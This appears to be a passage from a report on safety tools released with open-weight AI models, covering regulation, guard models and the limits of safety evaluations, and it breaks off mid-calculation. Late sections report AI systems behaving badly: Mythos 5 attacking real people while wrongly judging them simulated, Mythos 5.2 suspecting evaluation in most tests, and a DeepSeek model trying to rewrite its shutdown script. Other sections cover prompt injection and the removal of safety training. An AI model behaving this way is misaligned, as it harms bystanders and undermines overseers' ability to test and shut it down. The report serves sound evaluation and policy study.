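NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open tools for cybersecurity and AI safety. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported more than 25 founding members besides NVIDIA, and by 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members. It is now a project of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists IBM, Microsoft and Mistral as partners, but not Meta, Google, OpenAI or Alibaba.

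Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance work on separate tools. Microsoft has tools for automated attacks on models, Okta is working on identity checks for agents, and Mistral presented Shieldstral as its contribution. In *AI security has to be built in the open*, the alliance argues that safety discussions focus too much on the model. It wants the surrounding software to be open to inspection as well, including the parts that grant permissions, block actions and recover from failures. NVIDIA's August list of contributions includes digital signatures for agents' instruction files, but no watermark for generated content.

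The alliance also asks governments to treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and opposes blanket restrictions on open frontier systems. In support, NVIDIA cites a recent break-in at Hugging Face. By NVIDIA's account, closed AI tools could not distinguish the defenders from the attackers and blocked the defenders' investigation. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion.

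The incident is good evidence that safeguards outside a user's control can block legitimate work, but weaker evidence for the policy, because one case cannot show how often open models help defenders compared with attackers. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since it sells the chips people use to run these models.

In August the alliance's members published a draft scheme called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange). Organisations would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would warn those affected and publish advice on recurring failures. This could produce evidence of how safeguards fail in actual use, which model cards rarely contain. Outsiders would see the advice but probably not the individual reports.

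### Is this still bundling?

Llama Guard 4 clearly qualifies as part of a bundled release. Meta designed it for Llama 4, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a shared tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and image-reading component. Gemma Scope qualifies even more clearly. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard also count because their developers present them as members of their model families, although both work with other companies' models.

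Shieldstral is harder to classify. Mistral makes general-purpose models as well as this guard, but it offers the guard as a separate product. If common ownership were enough to make a bundle, almost any safety tool from a large AI company would qualify, and the term would be much less useful. It seems better to leave Shieldstral out until Mistral recommends it for a particular model family. The alliance is not a bundle either, because no single developer is responsible for the collection.

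Deployers already combine safety tools from different developers. Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail has documentation pages for both *Llama Guard* and *Qwen3Guard-Stream*. A common library makes it easier to replace Meta's guard with Alibaba's.

But such a swap may also change the policy. Llama Guard uses 14 hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons. Qwen's guard includes a category for "Politically Sensitive Topics", which a news site in Europe might not want to filter. gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral reduce this problem by letting deployers supply the policy, though deployers then have to write a good one.

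Portable tools give deployers more choice but also leave them with more testing to do. Six model families and six guards make 36 possible pairs, and if each developer tests only its own guard with its own models, 30 of those pairs are untested. A guard might do well on text from the family it was designed for but miss harmful answers in another model's style.

### Muse Glimmer

Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, it was the company's first open-weight model in more than a year. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it came with a 6,500-word essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, arguing for American open-source AI. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and runs on a well-equipped laptop or desktop. Meta trained it to imitate Muse Spark, a larger hosted model, and intends it for agents that write code or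 handle a user's files and messages.

Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compares its safety scores with those of two models of similar size:

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CI Memories, violations (lower is better) | 26.4 | 12.1 | 53.4 |
| CI Memories, coverage (higher is better) | 64.8 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Siren AgentDojo, successful attacks (lower is better) | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
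| Siren AgentDojo, utility (higher is better) | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.7 |

CI Memories tests privacy by measuring violations, where a model shares personal information it should have withheld, and coverage, which reflects how much of the information needed for a task it shares. AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection. Muse Glimmer did much better than the Qwen model on violations and attacks, but somewhat worse than Gemma on attacks and much worse on violations. Gemma's better results on these measures came with the lowest coverage and utility.

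An attack success rate of 28% is high for a model with access to someone's email. If an attacker can plant instructions in several messages, at least one will probably work. However, the test attacks may be harder to resist than those most users will meet.

Hugging Face reprinted the scores "as published", and they match those in Meta's model card, so they are not an independent measurement.

Meta's Muse Glimmer is not a bundled release in the sense used here because it comes without a guard model, evaluation suite or watermark, although Meta did build safety training into the model. *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the card for the compressed versions, lists everything in the release: the full weights, two compressed versions, a component for reading images, and a "drafter", a small model that speeds up generation by proposing blocks of tokens for the main model to check. Meta's *Muse Glimmer* collection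 on Hugging Face includes none of these safety tools either.

In the Muse Glimmer card, Meta "strongly" recommends that deployers add guardrails, but it doesn't name any. In the Llama 4 card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, Meta told developers that they should deploy tools such as Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield "with Llama models or other LLMs". The two passages are otherwise very similar.

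The card is also unclear about Meta's own tests. Meta writes that it evaluated systems made up of Muse Glimmer and "those safeguards" for filtering prompts and responses, but nothing earlier in the card identifies the safeguards. The phrase may be left over from an older card. If Meta used no filters, the description is wrong. If it used them, deployers need to know which ones in order to reproduce the tested system.

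Meta tested Muse Glimmer's chemical and biological knowledge and rated the risk "moderate or lower". For cyberattacks and loss of control, it inferred the same rating because Muse Glimmer is generally weaker than Muse Spark, which had received that rating. The comparison is reasonable for the model's abilities but less informative about safeguards. In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable partly because of protections around the hosted service, which people who download Muse Glimmer do not get.

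In September 2026, Meta still listed Llama Protections under "Safety" on its developer site, on the same menu as the Muse models. But Meta's documentation presents Prompt Guard 2 as support for Llama 3 and Llama 4, and Llama Guard 4 as a companion to Llama 4. Meta seems to have kept the tools, but only for the older Llama models.

Llama Guard 4 can screen Muse Glimmer's output, as it can any other model's, but a deployer has to know that the tool exists and accept a second, more restrictive licence to use it. Meta could have told deployers about the tool with one sentence in the model card.

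Memory is also an obstacle to adding a larger guard model. The smaller compressed version of Muse Glimmer, with image reading and the drafter, takes up about 20 GB of a 24 GB graphics card. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, so even at half a byte each it would need about 6 GB and would not fit in the remaining 4 GB. The smallest Qwen3Guard would need only about 1.2 GB at two bytes per parameter, less than the drafter's 1.6 GB. So the package had room for a small guard, and deployers can still add one from another company.

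According to SiliconANGLE, Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that Meta's next open release would come "soon" and that the company's board was adopting a structure for setting the safety criteria releases must meet.

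## What is bundling meant to achieve?

Meta and Google say their safety tools help deployers use open-weight models responsibly without building all the protection themselves. Meta also wants to standardise safety tests, build trust in the developers of open models and address risks named in its commitments to the White House. China, the EU and California have since passed laws that give companies a reason to use some of these tools, especially watermarks. Many of the legal duties fall on deployers, but download figures do not show how many deployers run the tools.

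### What developers say they want

When Meta launched Purple Llama, it said it wanted to "level the playing field" for developers. A large bank can hire people to collect thousands of harmful prompts and train a classifier on them, while a three-person company that makes a homework app probably can't. Llama Guard gives the small company a trained classifier to start from. Google's toolkit adds guidance on writing a safety policy, tuning a model for safety and evaluating the result. One version of the toolkit covered only English text models, so it would have been less useful for a homework app in Polish.

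Meta's second aim was to standardise safety tools. It based CyberSecEval on the CWE list of common software weaknesses and the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques. It also worked with the benchmark projects HELM and Papers With Code to include the tests in their comparisons. Harm categories have been only partly standardised, since they still differ between the guard models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI.

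Meta also said it wanted to build trust in the developers behind open models. The tools help make the case for open-weight release too, though Meta did not give that as a purpose. How much they help depends on what developers should have to show before publishing weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says developers should open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. By that standard, an optional guard model adds little to the case for release, because the people most likely to misuse the weights will not install it.

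Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, is more worried about restricting open models. He argues that if people cannot get them legitimately, many will turn to unapproved tools or offshore providers, where oversight is weaker. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom had evidence or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that people evade bans at work, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if developers stopped publishing weights. Gomes also thinks software safeguards are not enough on their own, and wants to combine them with international institutions, legal liability and chips that can verify what runs on them.

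In July 2023, Meta, Google, OpenAI and four other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Meta presented CyberSecEval as a way to address some of the risks named in those commitments, by measuring how often models suggest insecure code and how readily they help with cyberattacks. The companies had also promised to develop watermarks or other provenance marks for AI-generated audio and images. Purple Llama, the Meta project that included CyberSecEval, had no tools for this, though Llama 2 produced only text.

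### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) gave systems already on the market until 2 December. That period has ended, so the duty now covers old and new systems. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but that delay does not affect marking.

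Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, whoever offers the finished system must mark its output. OpenAI has this duty for ChatGPT. If a bank builds a customer chatbot on downloaded Gemma weights, the duty falls on the bank, because the Act treats it as a provider. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models themselves, although the EU encourages their developers to add marking. Google could therefore have published Gemma without a watermark, and the bank would still have had to mark its chatbot's output.

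A bundled watermark is useful to the bank for this reason, but it does not transfer the duty to Google. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) allow a company to use marking built into the system, supplied with the model or added by a third party, but the company remains responsible for proving compliance. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that a company relying on a model developer's marking must demonstrate that it works. A test that Google ran on its own servers may not be enough if the bank has changed the model or its settings.

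The provider must also give people who encounter the content a means of detection. William Fry reports that the Commission prefers publicly available, industry-standard detectors that people can run on their own machines. Companies may use their own or a third party's detector only until harmonised standards emerge. This is awkward for SynthID Text, because someone who finds a suspicious text would need to know which deployer's detector to try.

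The European Commission also announced a voluntary code of practice on marking in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that signatories generally have to combine methods, including digitally signed metadata (information stored in the file) and an invisible watermark. No single method is currently enough for images, audio, video, or text in a container such as a PDF. If the bank signed the code and sent customers AI-written letters as PDFs, SynthID Text would be only part of what it needed.

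*AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives the maximum fine for a breach as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

### EU duties for filters and tests

The Omnibus also created a duty that involves risk defence. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks this rule if the system is intended to generate such material, or if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The European Union's examples of suitable safeguards include refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters.

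It is unclear whether a separately downloaded guard model would satisfy this test. The regulation says that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a system is distributed, and it mentions open-source releases. But the safeguards must "reliably prevent" the prohibited output, and a filter that users have to find and install themselves does not seem very reliable. An image generator that refuses such requests by default is more likely to satisfy the test. The organisation using the system breaks the rule only if it uses it for the purpose of making the banned material.

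Evaluation suites are most relevant to the duties the Act places on developers of general-purpose models. All of these developers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also document their models for regulators and downstream companies, but the Act exempts most models with open weights and a free licence from this requirement. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks, even if the model's weights are open.

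The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For an invented model with 30 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24

That is about a quarter of the threshold, which means many models that fit on a laptop probably fall below it. Gomes criticises this reliance on training scale because small models can still be risky once modified. Someone who removes a model's safety training uses so little computing power that they do not take on the developer's duties, though rules for the finished system may still apply.

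The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the provision that gives developers of models already on the market by that date until 2 August 2027 to comply. Gemma 2, released in 2024, gets this extra time, but gpt-oss does not because OpenAI released it three days after the cut-off.

A separate voluntary code for these models, from July 2025, recognises that developers cannot easily monitor open weights after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the code encourages developers to focus on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to downstream users. Guard models and test suites can help with this, but the Act does not require developers to provide deployers with either.

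### California's rules for images, video and audio

California's AI Transparency Act was due to start on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) delayed it to 2 August. The state then rewrote the Act through SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California, according to the bill text on CalMatters (2026). Previously it applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users.

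These companies must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible. It must give the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The disclosure can link to a permanent web page with these details, so a watermark that holds only a short code may be enough. The company must also give the public a free tool that reads the disclosure, or direct people to a suitable tool from another company. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that SB 1000 removed the earlier duty to offer users a visible label.

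California's disclosure requirement doesn't cover text. The leaders of the group that worked on marking for the EU code said, in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, that the European rules were aligned with California's. That is broadly true of images, but a company whose chatbot produces only text has to mark its output in the EU and doesn't have to in California. An image watermark could therefore help a company comply in both places, but SynthID Text doesn't help with the Californian requirement.

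The developer of the system has the main duty, but licensees have duties too. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report what it did. The developer does not have to monitor licensees. This procedure will rarely apply to people who download open weights anonymously and switch off the watermark, since the developer usually won't know who they are. A deployer that builds a public image generator on someone else's weights may itself also count as the producer of a system.

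Sites that host model downloads will also be barred from knowingly offering a generative system that fails to add the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). This rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, and SB 1000 did not repeal it. The rule could encourage developers to build watermarking into their image models, because the main download sites might stop offering models without it.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so 30 days would cost $150,000. That is a serious sum for a small company but not for Google or Meta.

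### China's service and labelling rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, a few weeks after SenseTime launched SenseTrust. They make companies that offer generative AI to the public, including through an API, responsible for the content. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. Filters help with this duty. Özcan and colleagues observe that the measures apply to both open and closed models but focus more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour.

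Separate labelling measures followed on 1 September 2025. They require service providers to add visible labels in specified cases and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the provider. Online platforms must check for these labels when users publish content. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks, so SenseTrust's watermark is an optional addition to the metadata.

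SenseTime has these duties for its own chatbot and image generator, and a deployer that offers the public a service built on downloaded weights has them for that service.

| Duty | In force | Who bears it | Bundled tool that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: mark output and provide detection | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Whoever offers the finished system, often the deployer | Watermark and detector |
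| EU: prevent banned sexual material | 2 December 2026 | Whoever offers the system; users answer for deliberate misuse | Guard model or filter |
| EU: general-purpose model duties | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for older models | Model developer | Evaluation suite, mainly for systemic risk |
| California: hidden disclosure and free verification tool | 2 August 2026; current version since 30 September 2026 | System developer, with duties for licensees | Image, video or audio watermark and detector |
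| California: no downloads of non-compliant systems | 1 January 2027 | Hosting site | Watermark built into the release |
| China: responsibility for generated content | 15 August 2023 | Company serving the public | Guard model or filter |
| China: visible and hidden labels | 1 September 2025 | Company serving the public, plus online platforms | Watermark, as an optional addition |

### Tools that deployers can leave off

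A guard model can only stop harmful requests where deployers run it. If a guard catches 90% of the harmful requests it checks, but deployers run it on only 40% of the traffic where such requests occur, it stops 36% of them overall. Improving its detection rate to 95% would raise that to 38%, while extending its use to 60% of the traffic would raise it to 54%. For a tool that few deployers use, better documentation or a safer default could prevent more harm than a more accurate model.

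Even the 36% may be optimistic, since people who want harmful output have a reason to choose services without a guard or to run the model themselves. Supporters can reply that without these tools, many small deployers would realistically have no filter at all. That is a good argument for publishing the tools but a weaker one for releasing a dangerous model, because the developer cannot assume that the tools will be used.

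Developers could narrow the gap without making anything compulsory, for example by including the guard in the sample code that deployers copy, so that deployers would have to choose to leave it out. The new laws should also increase the use of watermarks, though they will have little effect on people already prepared to break the law.

### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Supplying tools can shift responsibility from the developer to the deployer. Google tells people who build with Gemma to consider safety, privacy, fairness and accountability for both the application and the model. Meta recommends that deployers filter every input and output. If a deployer does not use the filter and its chatbot gives a child dangerous advice, the developer can point out that it offered one.

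Some of this division is sensible. It is reasonable to expect a deployer to choose a suitable policy, because it knows whether its users are children or pharmacists, and the same answer about drug doses could be harmful to one group and necessary for the other. The deployer also controls the interface and can respond to complaints. But it is much less reasonable to expect a deployer to discover an undisclosed fault in the model, since only the developer knows what went into the training data, and a small deployer may not be able to test the model well enough to find its weaknesses.

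The law already places much responsibility on deployers. Besides the EU's marking duty, Gomes points to the revised Product Liability Directive, which can make companies that deploy modified models liable for the harm they cause. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. He argues that liability gives companies an economic incentive that technical safeguards alone do not. A deployer facing a claim would have more reason to run a guard model and keep records of its tests, though installing a popular tool would not necessarily be a defence.

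Responsibility is easier to divide if the developer states which safeguards it used in its own tests and which risks those safeguards leave open. Meta did not state which safeguards it used in its tests of Muse Glimmer.

### Marketing and dependence

A safety toolkit can also be good publicity. Meta said it wanted Purple Llama to build trust, and a developer can announce a new guard model more easily than prove that a release is safe. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They also argue that outsiders cannot verify whether companies follow such frameworks, or whether the frameworks work, without common standards and more transparency.

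A tool released for commercial reasons can still be useful. Researchers can download Llama Guard and measure its errors, whatever Meta hoped to gain from it. In its launch announcement, Meta also reported that its first tests had found meaningful cybersecurity risks in language models, which suggested insecure code and complied with malicious requests. Meta would probably have left that out if the release were purely marketing. The marketing objection is stronger for SenseTrust, because outsiders cannot reproduce its published percentages.

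When one supplier provides both the model and the safeguard, the two may share weaknesses, and the deployer may rely on that same company to find and fix them. If the safeguard is a hosted service, the supplier can also see the prompts, change the policy or raise the price. Gomes similarly argues that countries that depend on foreign AI services may have to send their data abroad, even when the service is cheap.

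Open weights reduce this dependence because a deployer can keep its own copy of a guard model, but someone still has to update the guard as new jailbreaks appear. Meta's latest open-weight release came without a new Llama Guard, so people who chose Meta's tools have reason to wonder how long it will maintain them.

Watermarks are harder to replace because a company that relies on a developer's watermark to comply with EU law needs a working detector for as long as the duty lasts. If the company switches to another model family, it may also have to change watermarks, while its old content still carries the previous one.

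### How many deployers use the tools?

The large numbers in announcements mostly refer to models rather than the tools released with them. In December 2023, Meta reported more than 100 million downloads of its Llama models on the day it launched Purple Llama, before deployers could have adopted the new tools.

Even a download count for the guard itself would not show how many people it protects. A company might download the guard once, copy it to 500 servers and screen millions of messages a day. Another company's automated test system might download it 200 times a day, adding 73,000 downloads a year without protecting any customers. Some people download the guard to study it, or try it and decide that it blocks too many harmless requests. The count also leaves out deployers who use the guard through a cloud service.

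Suppliers' accounts of their customers, such as SenseTime's banks and Meta's partners for audio watermark detection, are somewhat better evidence, but a list of partners does not show whether they use the detector in daily work. None of these figures measures the share of AI products that run a bundled guard model.

A useful survey would ask deployers which safeguards they run in their live products, on what share of traffic and with which thresholds. It would need to include small companies, which Meta said it wanted to help. Researchers could check some of the answers by sending test prompts to the products, although they could not tell from a refusal whether the guard or the main model had stopped the request. Watermarks in images should be easier to study now that California requires free verification tools. Researchers could generate images with a sample of public services and count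 how many carry a disclosure that these tools can read.

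## What do the bundled evaluations measure, and do the results hold after a model is modified?

An evaluation suite measures how often one version of a model fails on a chosen set of tasks. Suites help people compare models and find weaknesses, but the company that built the model usually picks the tasks, and some newer models often treat a task as a possible test. The results also do not carry over to altered copies. In one set of experiments, most original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but copies without their safety training complied with up to 95%. OpenAI tested a deliberately misused version of gpt-oss before releasing it. In December 2026, DeepSeek published rules for when it would withhold a model's weights.

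### How a suite produces a score

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a coding assistant suggests insecure code.

1. **Test items.** The developer collects 500 half-finished programs that a careless programmer might complete insecurely.
2. **System under test.** The assistant completes each program. The developer has to decide whether to test the model alone or the model with its filters.
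3. **Judge.** Someone or something decides whether each completion is insecure. This can be a person, a set of fixed rules or another language model.
4. **Failure rate.** If the judge finds 60 insecure completions, the rate is 60/500, or 12%.

The judge makes mistakes too. If it misses a fifth of the insecure completions and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 15%.

It also matters whether a suite tests what a model *can* do or what it *will* do. A model that refuses to write a phishing email gets a low score whether or not it could have written a good one. The refusal may be what matters to someone using a hosted chatbot, but the underlying ability is more important to someone deciding whether to publish weights, because other people can remove the refusals.

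### Eight risks in CyberSecEval 3

Meta released the third version of CyberSecEval in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested the Llama 3 models and several competitors for eight risks. The first four in this table are risks to outsiders whom an attacker might target, and the rest are to people who build or use applications.

| Risk | Test | Main limit | Result for Llama 3 |
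|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Model tries to deceive a simulated victim | Real people may behave differently | Moderately persuasive |
| Helping human attackers | Volunteers attempt hacking challenges | Could detect only large effects | No significant improvement |
| Attacking alone | Model carries out stages of a ransomware attack on a test machine | No extra tools or further training | Failed to exploit the machine effectively or keep access |
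| Finding and exploiting flaws | Small, artificial programs | Real software is much larger | 405B model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 23%, but no breakthrough |
| Prompt injection | Collection of attack prompts | One attempt per prompt | 405B failed 22% of tests, 8B failed 19% |
| Insecure code | Code completion and written instructions | Obvious flaws only | All models tested had the problem, with a 31% failure rate on completion |
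| Running malicious code | Requests to misuse a code-running tool | No jailbreaks or repeated attempts | More susceptible than competitors |
| Helping with cyberattacks | Requests for assistance | No jailbreaks or repeated attempts | Usually refused the most serious requests |

The phishing test shows how much results can depend on the judge. One language model invented a victim with a job, interests and a cultural background, and another played that victim in conversation with the model under test. A judge model then scored 250 conversations for each model tested. Meta used versions of Llama 3 without safety training so that refusals would not hide their abilities.

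To check the judge, four people rated each model's output in ten of the cases without knowing which model produced it. On a five-point scale, they gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Their scores correlated strongly with the judge's (r = 0.89), which is decent evidence that the judge ranks the models roughly as people would. Both the judge and the human raters saw conversations with a simulated victim, so the results don't show that the emails would fool real people.

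### The study with human attackers

For the human study, Meta recruited 62 of its employees, half experts in offensive security and half novices. They first attempted a hacking challenge with ordinary internet access, then a different one while also using Llama 3 405B as an assistant. The model did not significantly raise the share of attack stages they completed, though novices benefited marginally.

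This design makes the right comparison, since a real attacker already has a search engine. But everyone used the model in the second round, when they had some practice and may have been tired, so the effect of the model is hard to separate from the effect of going second. Success also varied widely from person to person, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects.

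A small study can find "no significant improvement" even if a model helps attackers enough to concern a defender. Suppose 15 of 30 people succeed at an attack without a model, and 22 of another 30 succeed with one. The success rate rises from 50% to 73%, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

### What guard models added

Meta released Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard alongside the suite and tested some risks with these tools in place. Wan and colleagues found that Prompt Guard significantly reduced successful prompt injections. Llama Guard 3 reduced compliance with requests to run malicious code or help with attacks, and Code Shield reduced insecure code suggestions. Meta presents these tools as protections for applications and hosted services.

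A guard's detection rate and the model's failure rate are not enough to calculate how much the guard helps. If 22 of 100 prompt injections succeed against the model alone and a guard catches 80 of the 100, the number that still succeed depends on which 20 the guard misses. If those 20 are a random selection, about four will succeed. If the attacks that succeed against the model also tend to evade the guard, as many as 20 could. Only testing the model and guard together can distinguish these cases, so Meta's combined test is useful.

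### What succeeded CyberSecEval 3

Meta published all the automated parts of CyberSecEval 3, and outsiders can still run them on newer models, but the original results are now out of date. Meta released CyberSecEval 4 in April 2025 but did not release an evaluation suite with Muse Glimmer.

The models have changed far more than the tests. In 2024, Llama 3 405B could not keep its access to a practice machine. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test, which means it tried to tamper with something they relied on (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The 2024 finding that models gave attackers little help is therefore not good evidence about current models.

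### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result comes from

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

If a model handles about 300 test requests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 1%. A service that receives a million such requests could therefore have up to 10,000 failures. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a failure.

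This calculation favours the developer because it assumes that the 300 prompts are representative of those the model will receive and that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses one failure in five, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Unrepresentative prompts are a much bigger problem, and no formula can correct for them. Attackers look for requests that work, so their success rate may be many times higher than the rate on a developer's list.

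### Choosing the items

A developer that writes its own test can make it too easy without meaning to. The two CyberSecEval 3 tests of malicious requests use single prompts, with no jailbreaks or repeat attempts. If a model complies with 5% of independent attempts, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The insecure-code test has a similar weakness, because it looks for obviously bad practices and misses bugs that depend on a program's more complex logic. Wan and colleagues list these limits beside their results, which is far more helpful than SenseTime's count of 30 tested "dimensions".

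A public test is also less reliable if the developer has trained on its questions. The model might then refuse every prompt in the test but still answer a reworded version of one.

Apertus 1.5 is a Swiss model family led by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Its team uses three safety tests to steer development and holds out the others (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The three tests show whether training achieved the team's aims. The held-out tests are better evidence of how the models handle unfamiliar requests, because nobody adjusted the models to improve those scores.

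The Apertus team also publishes its training data, so anyone can search it for questions from a held-out test, which is impossible with most open-weight models. Even with held-out tests, though, the same team chooses which tests to include, which remains a problem. Before release, the team also ran manual tests on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful health advice and defamation, and measured how often the models refused harmless requests.

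### Models that suspect a test

A model can also distort a result by recognising that it is being tested. When AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI reports this figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

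Mythos 5.2's suspicion in 96% of cases may not have made it behave better, since a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway. But this leaves very few cases in which the model had no such suspicion. A test with 500 cases would include only 20, and even if the model behaved perfectly in all of them, its true failure rate when unsuspecting could be as high as 14%. Adding more cases of the same kind is an inefficient way to solve this, and evaluators would do better to make their tests more realistic.

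Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

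Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The July incident strongly supports this, because the model wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation when the targets were real. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, since the model may behave differently when it doesn't.

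Evaluators often read the text a model writes while working through a problem to see whether it suspects it is being tested. They could easily miss a suspicion the model does not write down, so a low rate of stated suspicion does not prove that the test seemed real.

### One score for one configuration

A safety score applies to the particular combination of model, safeguards and settings that was tested. Apertus 1.5 has an optional "thinking" mode that makes it reason before answering. The weights are the same in both modes, but turning thinking on raises the smaller model's mathematics results by up to 20 points. If one setting can change a model's abilities that much, a safety test in one mode is weak evidence of how safe the model is in the other.

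The two sizes of Apertus 1.5 also differ in their safety-related training. Only the 8-billion-parameter model went through a final stage that aligned it with the project's charter, a published statement of how the models should behave. A deployer who needs the 70-billion-parameter model therefore cannot simply rely on the smaller model's scores.

Xu and colleagues report that the project has published its evaluation code and model checkpoints from the end of each main training stage. Researchers can therefore compare a version from before the alignment stages with the finished model. If the earlier version answers many more dangerous requests, it had the knowledge before alignment, and the finished model may still contain that knowledge but refuse the requests. If both versions lack the knowledge, someone who removes the refusals gains much less.

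External filters can make an even larger difference. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, commissioned the safety organisation Concordia AI to evaluate its DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the evaluators found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The 40% figure is the relevant one for people who download the weights, and it applies only until they modify the model.

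Many deployers modify the models they download. A bank may train one further on its own letters so that it writes in the right style. Such training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. The bank should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, because the developer measured its published score on the original model.

### The safety gap in Llama 3

Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals can do much more damage. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their safety training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. To measure compliance, they gave the models 283 dangerous open-ended requests and used a language model to judge the responses.

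The largest model answered about 85% of the knowledge questions correctly and the smallest about 55%. Removing the safety training hardly changed these scores, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the modified ones. Meta's training had therefore mostly taught the models to refuse questions they could answer.

The researchers multiplied the two measures to estimate each model's "effective dangerous capabilities". With the figures at the ends of these ranges, the calculation is:

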